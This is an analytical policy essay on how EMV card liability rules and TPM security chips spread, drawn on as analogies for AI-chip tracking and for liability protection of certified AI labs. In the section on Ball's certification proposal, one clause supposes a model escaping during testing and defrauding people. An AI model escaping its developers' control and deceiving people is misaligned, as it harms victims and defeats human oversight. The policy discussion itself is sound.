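American shops that kept outdated card readers saved money while others paid for the resulting fraud. In 2015, the card networks let shops keep their old readers but made them pay for any fraud that a new one would have stopped. More than nine in ten in-person card payments in the United States now use chips. It is less clear how fraud changed, and merchants spent a decade in court over who had to pay for it.

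### The rule of October 2015

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies the data can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a stolen code is useless for the next one. Mastercard's *EMV/Chip Frequently Asked Questions for Merchants* (2015) calls this "dynamic authentication", and it resembles the signed reply that an AI chip sends to a landmark server. The technical standard, EMV (named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa), protects a payment only if the bank has put a chip in the card and the merchant has a terminal that reads it.

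Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss from in-store fraud. The card networks then moved that loss to the merchant in one situation (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*).

| Who bears counterfeit fraud from 1 October 2015 | Merchant has a chip terminal | Merchant has only a stripe reader |
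|---|---|---|
| Bank has issued a chip card | Bank | Merchant |
| Bank has issued a stripe-only card | Bank | Bank |

The rule gave both banks and shops a reason to upgrade. A bank that issued chip cards could pass its fraud losses on to shops that still swiped them, and each new chip card increased the losses those shops faced. Mastercard, American Express and Discover applied a similar rule to lost and stolen cards, but Visa did not.

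The networks could enforce all this without a court. When a cardholder reports a payment they didn't make, their bank starts a *chargeback*. The company that processes the merchant's card payments takes the money from the merchant's account and returns it to the bank. The merchant can dispute the chargeback, but only after losing the money.

### A merchant's decision

A merchant deciding whether to upgrade would compare the yearly cost of a new terminal with the fraud losses it would prevent. Hayashi and colleagues collected figures from payment processors for a year before the rule and the year after it took effect. Their results for in-person Visa and Mastercard payments, excluding debit payments over PIN networks, show how much the losses varied by trade.

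| Type of merchant | Fraud loss per $1 million of sales, before | Fraud loss per $1 million of stripe sales, after | Share of in-person sales made by chip, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | $141 | $2,543 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | $51 | $1,256 | 46% |
| Travel | $325 | $896 | 18% |
| Petrol stations | $131 | $529 | 1% |
| Restaurants and bars | $98 | $299 | 13% |

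On chip payments, merchants lost only about $1 per million. Suppose a terminal costs $600 to buy and set up and lasts four years, or $150 a year. With $300,000 of yearly card sales, a grocer would save about $377 a year by upgrading and should do so, while a restaurant would save $90 and should wait. At these rates, the terminal pays for itself once yearly card sales exceed about $120,000 for the grocer and $500,000 for the restaurant.

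Department and grocery stores stood to lose the most and had moved furthest towards chips, which suggests that merchants responded to the incentive. But many of these stores belong to large chains, and processors may have served large customers first, so the incentive may not fully explain the difference.

Small shops also had trouble working out their own risk. The losses in the table are averages that include swiped cards without a chip, for which the bank still paid for fraud. Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards* reports that only 52.2 percent of major-brand American cards had chips at the end of 2016. A shop that kept swiping could therefore expect its losses to grow as banks issued more chip cards. In a guide on the U.S. Treasury's *Navigating the EMV Liability Shift* page, a processor acknowledged that some sources told merchants to upgrade at once and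 others to wait and see.

Merchants could not accept chip payments on a new terminal until someone had certified it. This normally took three to four weeks, according to Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10*, but four to six months for systems that combined one company's software with another's hardware and a third's payment processing. Medium-sized merchants had the most trouble. Those who had installed terminals but were still waiting for certification had to pay for fraud as if they had not upgraded. Some salespeople took advantage of the deadline by leasing terminals at exorbitant prices and claiming that Visa required them.

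Banks, merchants and cash-machine operators spent an estimated $10.5 billion preparing for the change in 2015, and merchants paid most of it. Visa later gave merchants some relief. From July 2016 it stopped banks from charging back counterfeit purchases under $25, and from October it limited chargebacks to ten per account. Both concessions lasted until April 2018.

Petrol stations got the longest delay. The networks set October 2017 as the deadline for fuel pumps, then moved it to October 2020, and during the pandemic to April 2021. A pump's card reader is part of the machine, so upgrading it costs far more than replacing a terminal on a counter. If new readers for a whole station cost $60,000 and last ten years, they cost the owner an average of $6,000 a year. At $529 of fraud per $1 million of card sales, a station with $2 million in annual card sales would lose $1,058 a year. So even a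 station liable for fraud would have waited unless its losses rose nearly sixfold.

Criminals probably took advantage of the delay. Petrol stations' loss rate on swiped cards was four times their earlier rate on all in-person payments, even though the pumps were exempt from the new liability rule. Hayashi and colleagues infer that fraud at the stations had increased. That is likely, but the rule did apply to the tills inside station shops, so it may explain part of the rise.

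### How quickly chips spread

Chips were used for 1.98 percent of in-person payments in the United States at the end of 2015 and 18.61 percent a year later, according to EMVCo, which maintains the chip standard. Digital Transactions reported that the share reached 53.5 percent in 2018. A February 2025 Kansas City Fed briefing by its economist Fumiko Hayashi put the 2022 share at nearly 90 percent for credit and ordinary debit cards, but only 60 percent for prepaid cards. EMVCo's figure for 2024 is 93.51 percent.

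Early uptake looked much higher when measured by cards than by payments. At the end of 2016, more than half of American cards had a chip, but fewer than one in five in-person payments used it. Banks had added the chips before enough terminals could read them.

Countries where governments pushed for chips generally had them earlier. Britain began in 2002 and had almost finished by 2006. France announced a national rollout in 2003 and completed it by the end of 2006. The United States reached 90 percent about seven years after the liability shift and eleven years after Visa's first announcement.

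This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mandates or liability, though it makes mandates look faster. Britain's card industry also used a liability shift, from January 2005. Federal rules complicated the American upgrade by requiring every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks. Visa and Mastercard did not start signing the necessary technical agreements with smaller debit networks until February 2014, about a year and a half before the deadline.

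Chip-card use in America later grew partly because merchants and customers also wanted contactless payment. Many of the new terminals accepted cards and phones that customers could tap instead of inserting, and tapping became popular during the pandemic. Liability for fraud may have persuaded shops to buy the terminals, and convenience gave them another reason to use them. A location check offers a data centre much less benefit, mainly a better view of its own machines.

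### What happened to the fraud

In the first year of the rule, merchants' fraud losses on in-person payments rose from $102 to $688 per million dollars of sales (1.02 to 6.88 basis points). Hayashi and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the change in who paid for fraud, because national figures showed no increase in total fraud on swiped cards. The size of the change is uncertain because their data cover only 20 to 30 percent of payments and come from partly different processors in the two years. Merchants' tiny losses on chip payments are also a poor measure of chip security, since banks pay for most fraud on those payments.

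The Kansas City Fed briefing covers all debit card fraud, regardless of who paid for it, and separates two kinds of network. *Dual-message* networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, use the same system as credit cards and have traditionally relied on signatures. *Single-message* networks, such as STAR and Pulse, began as cash machine networks and usually ask for a PIN.

The 2023 column in the next table uses the briefing's method with newer data from the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a survey of large debit card issuers. For example, counterfeit fraud on dual-message networks was 3.05 basis points of all sales, and 38.1 percent of sales by value were in person, so counterfeit fraud was 3.05 / 0.381 = 8.0 basis points of in-person sales.

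| Counterfeit fraud, basis points of in-person debit sales | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-message networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Single-message networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Counterfeit fraud on the dual-message networks was therefore about as common in 2021 as before the change, and only slightly less common in 2023. The debit figures don't support an industry analyst's claim to Digital Transactions that the liability shift had brought the "rapid near-elimination of counterfeit card fraud".

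This is probably because American chip cards still have a magnetic stripe. Criminals copy the stripe's data with devices attached to cash machines and fuel pumps, then make a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. A terminal that can't read the chip may fall back on the stripe. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud was around 0.1 basis points in 2021. Many merchants abroad had stopped accepting stripes by the time the United States switched, so criminals had less use for copied data. A security mechanism for AI chips would have the same weakness if an owner could claim that the secure check was broken and send an unsigned report instead.

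Losses from lost and stolen cards nearly tripled on dual-message networks, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021. A chip does not verify that the person using the card is its owner. The networks did not require a PIN, and in 2018 they also stopped requiring a signature.

These figures cover debit cards from large banks, which account for more than two thirds of debit spending. Hayashi had to assume that those banks' customers shop in person as often as everyone else's. Counterfeit fraud on dual-message networks didn't fall much in these data, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much fraud the chips prevented. American fraud might have risen without chips, because criminals were turning to the United States as other countries upgraded.

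The shift in who paid is clearer. On dual-message networks, banks' losses from in-person debit fraud fell after 2015 while merchants' and cardholders' losses rose. By 2021 merchants were losing 7.9 basis points, banks 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. The increase for cardholders is odd because neither the law nor the networks' rules on refunds had changed. Banks may have become stricter about refunds, or cardholders slower to report fraud, but nobody has established the cause.

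Merchants have recovered little of this money through lower *interchange* on debit cards from large banks. Interchange is the fee that a merchant's bank pays the card's issuer on each purchase, and its average on these cards has barely changed since 2011, when a federal cap took effect. Most of these banks charge close to the maximum. In a competitive market, a bank that bears less fraud should charge less, but a capped price may not fall when costs do, because the seller wanted to charge more in the first place. The Merchants Payments Coalition complains in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* that its members pay for fraud twice, through these fees and again through chargebacks.

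### Did the fraud move online?

A chip does not protect online purchases, where the customer types in the card number. In many countries, online fraud rates jumped soon after chips arrived, presumably because criminals went where the defences were weaker. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no such jump in American debit data. On dual-message networks, the rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years.

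Hayashi suggests that criminals had little reason to move online because they could still use copied stripes and stolen cards in American shops. American websites also had more time to build defences than websites in countries that adopted chips in the early 2000s.

The Federal Reserve's report on the 2023 data does describe a move from in-person to online fraud. By 2023, online fraud made up 54.3 percent of debit fraud losses. That share can rise even if the rate of online fraud stays constant, because online spending can grow. Online spending on dual-message debit cards grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. At a constant rate of 15 basis points, fraud losses on that spending would have grown from $540 million to $2.7 billion without any change in criminals' habits.

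Merchants are generally liable for online fraud, so the growth of online shopping raises their losses whatever happens in shops. Their share of all debit fraud losses rose from 38.3 percent in 2011 to 49.9 percent in 2023. The Federal Reserve attributes a large part of the increase to online sales, while the Merchants Payments Coalition blames Visa and Mastercard.

Online payments have a separate liability shift. If a merchant confirms the customer's identity through a system called 3D Secure, for example with a one-time password, the bank bears the cost of any fraud. Merchants in Britain, Australia and the European Union have adopted it widely, and European law requires strong authentication for many online payments. American merchants have used it much less, probably because an extra step at the checkout makes some customers give up. A merchant may prefer paying for a little fraud to losing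 those sales. Similarly, if a compliance mechanism drives away customers or slows down an AI chip, offering to relieve the chip's owner of liability may not be enough to get the mechanism adopted.

### The merchants' lawsuit

In March 2016 a Florida grocer, B&R Supermarket, sued Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover. B&R and a liquor retailer had received 220 chargebacks in nine months and blamed the new rule for 212 of them, according to Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks*. The merchants argued that the four networks had broken antitrust law by agreeing to impose nearly identical rules on the same day.

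If Visa alone had shifted liability, a merchant without a chip terminal could have encouraged customers to pay with Mastercard, and Visa would have had to soften its rule or offer lower fees. The merchants said the networks removed that choice by moving together, and so transferred billions of dollars in losses from banks to shops. The networks denied this, and similar rules can also arise without an agreement, since each company can see what its rivals announce. But in September 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case before trial, citing evidence of a common motive to conspire, according to MLex's *Visa, Mastercard, Amex, Discover must face US antitrust case over fraudulent charges* (2024).

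The networks then settled for $231.7 million. Visa agreed to pay $119.7 million, Mastercard $79.8 million, American Express $20 million and Discover $12.2 million, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M*. A court approved the settlement on 28 April 2026, according to *Credit Card Chip Settlement*, a page by the merchants' lawyers, Robbins LLP. The networks admitted no wrongdoing, the court never decided whether they had broken the law, and the liability rule remains in force.

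The fund covers unreimbursed chargebacks from the first two years, but it equals only 2.2 percent of what the industry spent preparing for chips in 2015. Robbins represented hundreds of thousands of merchants. If 200,000 of them shared the fund equally, each would receive less than $1,160 before legal fees.

AI companies that wanted to copy the card networks would face the same difficulty. If Nvidia alone charged resellers for missing chips, some would switch to AMD. But if both companies agreed on the charge, their customers could sue them. A law that required the charge would avoid both problems.

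### A security standard enforced by contract

The networks took a different approach to the card data that merchants store. Since 2004 they have required companies that handle card numbers to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, which covers areas such as encryption, passwords and software updates. The networks can enforce this private mandate by fining a merchant's bank when the merchant fails to comply, and the bank usually passes the fine on under its contract with the merchant.

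Merchants pay for the security work and the assessment. The largest generally need a yearly inspection by a qualified assessor, whom they usually choose and pay. Most small shops instead fill in a questionnaire about their own practices. Verizon, whose staff carry out such assessments, reported that 55 percent of the organisations in its data fully met the standard at an interim check in 2016, and 28 percent in 2019. Those organisations are not a random sample, but the figures suggest that many companies pass the yearly assessment and then let their security lapse.

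Some certified companies have suffered large data thefts. Heartland, a payment processor, passed an assessment in 2008, the same year criminals were stealing data on about 130 million cards from its network. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking data on 40 million cards. Visa said in 2009 that no company had yet been fully compliant when it was breached. That may be true, but it is easy to find a failure after a breach when the standard has hundreds of detailed requirements.

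A PCI certificate therefore gives a merchant little protection after a breach. The merchant still has a reason to guard the data, since it can owe the banks millions, but the certificate is less valuable as a result. The chip rule was clearer, because a merchant that installed a certified terminal knew that the bank would bear counterfeit fraud. A terminal also doesn't stop working because an administrator forgot an update. An AI lab's safeguards are more like a retailer's computer security than like a chip terminal, because they need constant maintenance and a yearly audit can miss a lapse.

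### Who would play the card network's part?

For AI chips, Nvidia comes closest to a card network, since its tracking tool could identify missing chips and its sales contracts could let it charge customers for them. But a bank that loses money to fraud has a strong reason to recover it from the merchant. When a chip goes missing, nobody outside Nvidia has a similar claim, so Nvidia would have to penalise its own customers for a loss it hadn't suffered.

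A government could take on the role by requiring resellers to post a bond and keeping a fixed sum from it for each missing chip, instead of trying to value the harm to national security. It would still have to find out which chips were missing, whereas cardholders find fraudulent charges for free by reading their statements.

Companies that don't upgrade also face different incentives in the two cases. Criminals with counterfeit cards look for shops that still swipe, and those shops lose their goods. As more merchants upgrade, the rest attract more fraud and have more reason to follow. A reseller that doesn't check its customers gains sales when smugglers seek it out. Without a penalty, each reseller that adopts tracking makes it more profitable for the others not to.

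Insurers could take over part of the card network's role for harm done with AI models. An insurer could charge labs less if they ran good filters and refuse to cover labs that didn't. But a lab will buy such insurance only if it expects to be liable for the harm.

### Protection for certified AI labs

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes to reward labs that adopt safeguards by protecting them from some lawsuits. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety and security standards. A lab could choose one of these organisations, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. People harmed by a customer's misuse of the lab's model could then not sue the lab for damages. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct by the lab, or harm from its own use of a model, for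 example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse of a technology with so many uses. Fraud victims can't sue the telephone company just because the fraudster used a phone. Juries without technical expertise would set the first standards, in whatever order cases arose, and lawyers would pursue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. Only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

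More labs would join if they expected lawsuits to cost them more. If certification costs $5 million, a lab that expects misuse claims to cost it $2 million a year will stay out unless the certificate also brings in customers, while a lab that expects claims of $50 million will join. Ball's proposal therefore relies on the threat of the lawsuits it would replace, and a state could make certification more attractive by making labs clearly liable for misuse.

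Labs would also choose their certifiers, which could encourage certifiers to be lenient. In Chile, competition among vehicle inspectors led them to pass more cars. To counter this, Ball proposes that the commission be able to revoke a negligent certifier's licence, in which case every lab it had certified would lose protection. Labs would then have a reason to avoid a certifier that accepted careless rivals.

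The threat of revocation may be too weak to stop labs from choosing lenient certifiers, though. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $50 million to a lab, a lenient certifier saves it $3 million a year, and there is a 2 percent chance each year that the commission will revoke the certifier's licence. The lab's expected loss is $1 million a year, so it still prefers the lenient certifier. The chance of revocation would have to exceed 6 percent to change its choice. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covered most of the industry, since that would expose all those labs to lawsuits at once.

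Ball's certificate differs most from the card rule in who takes over the loss. A merchant that installs a chip terminal passes its liability for counterfeit fraud to the bank, which can afford the loss and can improve its own defences. No other company takes on a lab's liability for misuse when the lab obtains a certificate. The victim can still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

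This also changes what a lab will spend on safety. Suppose a new filter would cost $5 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm to outsiders. A lab that had to pay for the harm would install it. A protected lab would save nothing by installing it, so its only reasons to do so would be conscience, concern for its reputation or an instruction from the certifier. The certifier could require the filter only if it knew about it.

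Liability can work when outsiders are harmed, but only if they can claim against someone able to pay. The card system did not have to solve this problem for banks and merchants, because both belong to it and one can always bill the other. Cardholders have no say in the cards or the terminals, and their share of debit fraud losses rose from less than 2 percent in 2011 to 21.8 percent in 2023.

A closer copy of the card rule would make certified labs pay into a fund for victims, much as a tax on vaccines finances compensation for vaccine injuries. Labs would gain protection from unpredictable verdicts without leaving victims to bear the loss. Charging lower fees to labs with better safety records would also restore some of the incentive to install the filter. Ball suggests a different compromise, which would protect labs only when the harm is below a limit, such as $500 million in property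 damage. Victims of a larger disaster could then sue the lab, although the damage might exceed the lab's assets.

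## The Trusted Platform Module: how a security chip became standard in PCs

Almost every new PC contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that can prove which software the computer has started. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the standard, says more than two billion devices have one. No law or liability rule required ordinary buyers to get a TPM. Manufacturers paid a dollar or two per PC at first and almost nothing later. But in 2021 Microsoft made the TPM one of several requirements for Windows 11, and many owners of older PCs faced a much larger bill.

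### What a TPM does

A TPM stores cryptographic keys, records what software has started and signs that record on request. To build the record, each program takes a digital fingerprint of the next one before starting it and sends the fingerprint to the TPM. The TPM combines it with the value already in its register:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program).

A hash is a calculation whose result changes completely if any part of the input changes. A PC that starts the same software in the same order always produces the same value. Malware that loads early changes the value and can't change it back, because until the PC restarts, software can only add to the register.

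Microsoft's disk-encryption program, BitLocker, relies on the TPM to release the key to the disk only if the startup values match an earlier snapshot (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2015, *fTPM*). A thief who moves the disk to another computer can't read it. Attestation works much as it does on AI chips. For example, an employer's server can check a PC's signed values before letting the PC onto the company network.

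According to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, a TPM is passive and only responds to commands. Installing one therefore achieves little until someone writes software that uses it.

### Business PCs and the Pentagon

*Chip-Based Security Finds New IT Niches* (Spooner, 2005) reported that IBM introduced security chips in business PCs in 1999. That year IBM, Intel, Microsoft and others formed the alliance that became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. Its open standard helped lower the price of the chips and gave software companies a common design to write for. By August 2005, Dell, HP, Lenovo and most other large manufacturers sold business PCs with Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). The research firm IDC forecast that shipments would grow from about 20 million in 2005 to over 250 million by 2010. Spooner's interviewees expected hard-to-use software, not cost, to be the biggest barrier to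 adoption by consumers and small businesses. A vice president at the PC maker Gateway called the existing programs "cryptic at best".

The US Army began buying laptops with TPMs in March 2006, before it had fully connected them to any software, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006). The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the policy to all new computers where the technology was available. Officials who bought a machine without a TPM had to justify it in writing.

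The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) gave future software as the reason for requiring TPMs. It also said that most new equipment already came with a TPM as standard and that nobody would have to retrofit old computers, so the rule cost the department very little. But the department did not yet allow BitLocker, the best-known program that used the chip, because the program had not passed the government's cryptography tests.

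The Pentagon's rule probably didn't start the spread of TPMs. A year earlier, IDC had predicted that 80 percent of laptops would have one by 2009. At most, the rule gave manufacturers a reason not to drop the chip from their business PCs to save money.

### From a two-dollar chip to a free function

A separate TPM added about $1 to $2 to the cost of a PC, according to a Microsoft patent first filed in 2011 (Thom, Cox and colleagues, *Trustzone-based integrity measurements and verification using a software-based trusted platform module*, 2016). That is little for one buyer, but it comes to $250 million to $500 million a year on 250 million PCs. Manufacturers often left the TPM out because buyers saw it as optional, so software developers had little reason to write programs that used it.

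Separate chips have since become cheaper. *ESAU* (2026), a paper on securing small connected devices, quotes 20 to 80 cents each for a batch of 4,000 Infineon security chips, which it treats as generic TPMs. Building the function into another component saves even more. In 2005 Gateway and HP were already using a network chip with a built-in TPM.

Microsoft's engineers wrote a TPM as firmware that runs in a protected area of the main processor. The patent calls this "virtually zero-cost". Microsoft used it in millions of tablets and phones, and from about 2013 Intel and AMD built similar functions into their PC processors. The companies still had to pay engineers to design and maintain the firmware, but could spread that expense over hundreds of millions of processors.

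The saving came with drawbacks. The Trusted Computing Group rates separate chips as the most secure, because their makers design them to resist physical tampering. Firmware TPMs can also interfere with the rest of the computer. In 2022 AMD acknowledged that its built-in TPM was making some PCs stutter, and suggested that affected owners could buy a separate chip to use until it released a fix.

Microsoft made the TPM compulsory for manufacturers once the function was nearly free. Since 28 July 2016, new PC models have had to ship with the current version, TPM 2.0, switched on. CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016) reported that Microsoft enforced this through its Windows hardware certification programme. Manufacturers bore the cost, but many only had to turn on a feature already in the processor.

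### Installed, switched on and relied upon

The consortium's figure of two billion is the number of devices with a TPM installed. The software company Lansweeper audited its customers' computers just before Windows 11 came out in 2021 to find out how many TPMs were ready for use. The audit covered about 30 million devices in 60,000 organisations, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses*. My TechDecisions gives the detailed results, and htxt gives those of a second audit a year later.

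| Result of the audit | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations whose TPM passed | About 50% | About 65% |
| Workstations whose TPM failed | Over 19% | Over 15% |
| Workstations with no compatible TPM, or with it switched off | 28% | 20% |
| Workstations whose processor passed | 44.4% | 57.3% |
| Physical servers with TPM 2.0 switched on | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The audits put PCs without a compatible TPM, which may need new hardware, in the same group as PCs whose TPM was switched off, which need only a settings change. Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* notes that most motherboards sold to people who build their own PCs come with the TPM turned off.

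Windows 11 gave owners a reason to turn the TPM on. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that Windows 11 had a billion users, according to Thurrott's *Windows 11 Now Has Over One Billion Users* (2026). Apart from unsupported installations, all of their PCs should have a working TPM 2.0, so the number of Windows 11 users is a rough minimum for the number of TPMs switched on.

Reliance on the TPM is much harder to measure. Since 2024, Windows 11 has automatically encrypted the disk on most new PCs whose owners sign in with a Microsoft account, so TPM-based encryption must be widespread. But counting encrypted disks would overstate how many depend on a TPM, because BitLocker can also work without one.

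Attestation is probably rarer, because it needs someone at the other end who will turn away a PC that fails. Some employers and Riot Games do this because they have their own reasons to care about the result. Since 2021, Riot has required TPM 2.0 to play its shooting game *Valorant* on Windows 11, because the chip helps it keep banned cheaters out.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that organisations can install security chips long before they rely on them. In November 2024, 17 years after the department's purchasing rule, the NSA's *TPM Use Cases* still only recommended that defence bodies use TPMs to keep track of equipment and check that computers had started safely. These two uses most resemble checks on AI chips.

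### The Windows 11 requirements

Windows 11 also requires a fairly recent processor, generally an Intel model from late 2017 onward or an AMD model from 2018 onward. Microsoft defended this requirement on security grounds, such as newer processors' ability to isolate sensitive parts of Windows from the rest of the system.

News reports often blamed the TPM for problems that the processor requirement caused. TechRadar's headline was about the TPM, but its main figure was the share of workstations with an acceptable processor, which it reported as only 44.4 percent being able to upgrade automatically. Intel had built TPM functions into its processors for several years before 2017, so many PCs from those years could meet the TPM requirement but not the processor requirement.

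The 2022 audit gives a rough idea of how many PCs the TPM requirement alone excluded. About 43 percent of workstations failed on the processor and about 35 percent on the TPM, including those where it was switched off. Depending on how many failed on both, the TPM requirement excluded between zero and 35 percent of workstations beyond those already excluded by their processors. The figure is probably nearer zero, because old PCs tend to fail on both counts and some owners could simply switch the TPM on. Lansweeper itself later gave the share of ineligible workstations in 2022 as just over 42 percent, which is the processor figure alone.

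That share had fallen to 32 percent by October 2023, according to *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2023). Companies replace their PCs every few years anyway, so the real cost of the requirements comes from replacing some of them early. If a company retires a $600 PC after six years when it would have lasted eight, it loses a quarter of the PC's value, or $150, which is at least 75 times the cost of a separate TPM.

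### The price of staying on Windows 10

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Owners who couldn't upgrade or chose not to could sign up for extended security updates, on terms that varied with the type of customer and their location.

| Owner | Price of extended updates |
|---|---|
| Business | $61 per PC for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third |
| Household in most countries | $30, or free for owners who backed up their settings to Microsoft's cloud or spent 1,000 points from its rewards scheme |
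| Household in the European Economic Area | Free with a Microsoft account, without the backup |

Microsoft dropped the backup condition in Europe after the consumer group Euroconsumers objected to it.

The price of updates doubles each year, which gives businesses a growing reason to replace their PCs. For a company that owns the $600 PC, replacing it a year early costs $75, slightly more than the $61 for a year of updates. Replacing it two years early costs $150, less than the $183 for two years of updates.

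Microsoft had planned only one year of extended Windows 10 updates for households, but in June 2026 it added a second free year, ending on 12 October 2027. It made the change as a memory shortage was pushing up the price of new PCs (James, 2026, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*), and announced it in an editor's note on an old blog post (Bissett, 2026, *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*). Owners who had already replaced a PC to meet the first deadline received no compensation, and may be slower to trust the next one.

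Owners who neither upgrade nor sign up face a greater security risk. Bissett cites a count of 966 security fixes in Microsoft's September 2026 update, including two for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. A Windows 10 PC outside the programme received none of them.

Estimates of how many PCs remain on Windows 10 vary widely. In late 2025 Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, estimated that about 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but hadn't upgraded, and that about as many couldn't run it, according to Pureinfotech's *1 Billion PCs still stuck on Windows 10 defying upgrade, Dell confirms*. Dell sells PCs, so it has an interest in a high estimate. If Clarke was right about the split, hardware requirements held back only about half of the PCs still on Windows 10.

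StatCounter's market share estimates, based on visits to some 1.5 million websites, imply a smaller total. They put Windows 11 at just over 55 percent of Windows PCs in October 2025 and Windows 10 at 41.7 percent, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind* (2025). Windows 11 had not yet reached a billion users, so those shares imply at most about 760 million PCs on Windows 10.

Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026) put Windows 11's market share at 72.8 percent that month, up 10.4 points from the month before. The jump can't be real, because combined with Microsoft's count of a billion users, it would mean that more than 160 million PCs switched in one month. The share was 68.9 percent in July, according to IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026), and Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) put it above 70 percent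 in early October. It was probably around 70 percent for most of 2026, with no clear trend.

### Resistance and workarounds

Early critics worried that the TPM would serve companies at the expense of the PC's owner. A film studio could, for example, block its films from playing on computers whose software it hadn't approved. The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called the idea "treacherous computing". The consortium replied that it had not designed the TPM to control copying and that a TPM alone could not do so. Raj and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledged that this fear and weak security in early versions had given the TPM a mixed history. The fear faded as people came to know the chip mainly for protecting data on stolen laptops. Distrust of location checks may last longer because they do less for a chip's owner.

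China restricted foreign TPMs and developed its own standard, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which uses Chinese encryption methods. Lenovo sold PCs with a Chinese security chip, and Intel lists a TPM accessory for the "Rest of World except China". Manufacturers had to support two designs or leave the function out of PCs for the Chinese market. TPM 2.0 eased the problem by allowing a choice of encryption methods, but such a choice would not remove the objection to a mechanism that sends reports to an American company.

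Individual owners found ways around the Windows 11 checks. Microsoft allowed people to install the system manually on PCs with unsupported processors, and outside programmers wrote tools that skip the checks. Nobody has a reliable count of these installations. Owners had no reason to avoid the 2016 rule, since it applied only to new models and cost almost nothing. Meeting the 2021 requirements could mean buying a new PC, and many owners must have preferred to spend an hour on a workaround.

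### How much of the spread was due to the requirements

The causes of the TPM's spread are hard to separate because its price fell, the standard improved, laptop theft became a bigger worry and Microsoft tightened its rules, all within about 15 years. TPMs were common in business PCs before any large buyer or software company demanded them, but this history can't show how many home PCs would have one today if Microsoft had left the choice to manufacturers.

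Servers offer a partial comparison because many of the same companies make them, but Microsoft left the TPM optional for most uses of Windows Server 2016. In Lansweeper's 2021 audit, about half of workstations had a TPM that passed, compared with only 1.5 percent of physical servers. Servers also sit in locked rooms, where theft is less of a worry, and buyers often have to order the TPM as an accessory. Still, the gap is so large that Microsoft's requirement probably explains a good part of it. A low price alone apparently didn't persuade most server owners to install a TPM and turn it on.

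Microsoft could impose its rule because PC makers needed its certification and most buyers wanted Windows. Nvidia has similar power over neoclouds that want its chips, and has used that power to require its tracking tool. But no outside company sets terms for Nvidia's own chips in this way, except perhaps the large cloud providers that buy them.

### Caliptra: sharing the cost of design

Some of those cloud providers are already trying to influence data-centre chip security. In 2022 Microsoft and Google, with AMD and Nvidia, launched Caliptra, an open-source design for a security block that chipmakers can build into their own processors. Like a TPM, the block gives a chip an identity and lets it prove what firmware it is running. The block doesn't measure location, but a location check could use its signature.

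Anyone can use the Caliptra design free of charge, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project. The four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. They compete to sell chips or cloud services, but none gains much from having a different security block. Sharing one also lets outsiders inspect the design for flaws, which may reassure foreign customers who suspect a back door.

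Small designers could save the most. In the earlier example, a $50 million design cost a small company $2,500 per chip. If the company used a free design and paid only $5 million for fitting and testing, the cost would fall to $250 per chip. The founders still pay engineers to maintain the design. In October 2026, the CHIPS Alliance (2026) conference programme described testing work on version 2.2 by Google, Microsoft and the engineering organisation lowRISC.

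SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an analyst's report written soon after the launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the block in all processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centres. This requirement would put more pressure on chipmakers than the Pentagon put on PC makers in 2007, because a few cloud companies account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. It would not directly affect chips sold to a neocloud in Malaysia, but a designer that built the block into a chip for Microsoft would have little reason to remove it for other customers.

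Four years after Caliptra's launch, it is unclear whether any AI chip on sale contains it. Axiado, a small American chip company, says that its server-control chip does, but that chip manages and protects the server rather than training or running large AI models. The founders could resolve this by listing the products that include Caliptra. A regulator that wanted to rely on Caliptra would need such a list and a way to confirm that each chip's owner had left the function switched on.

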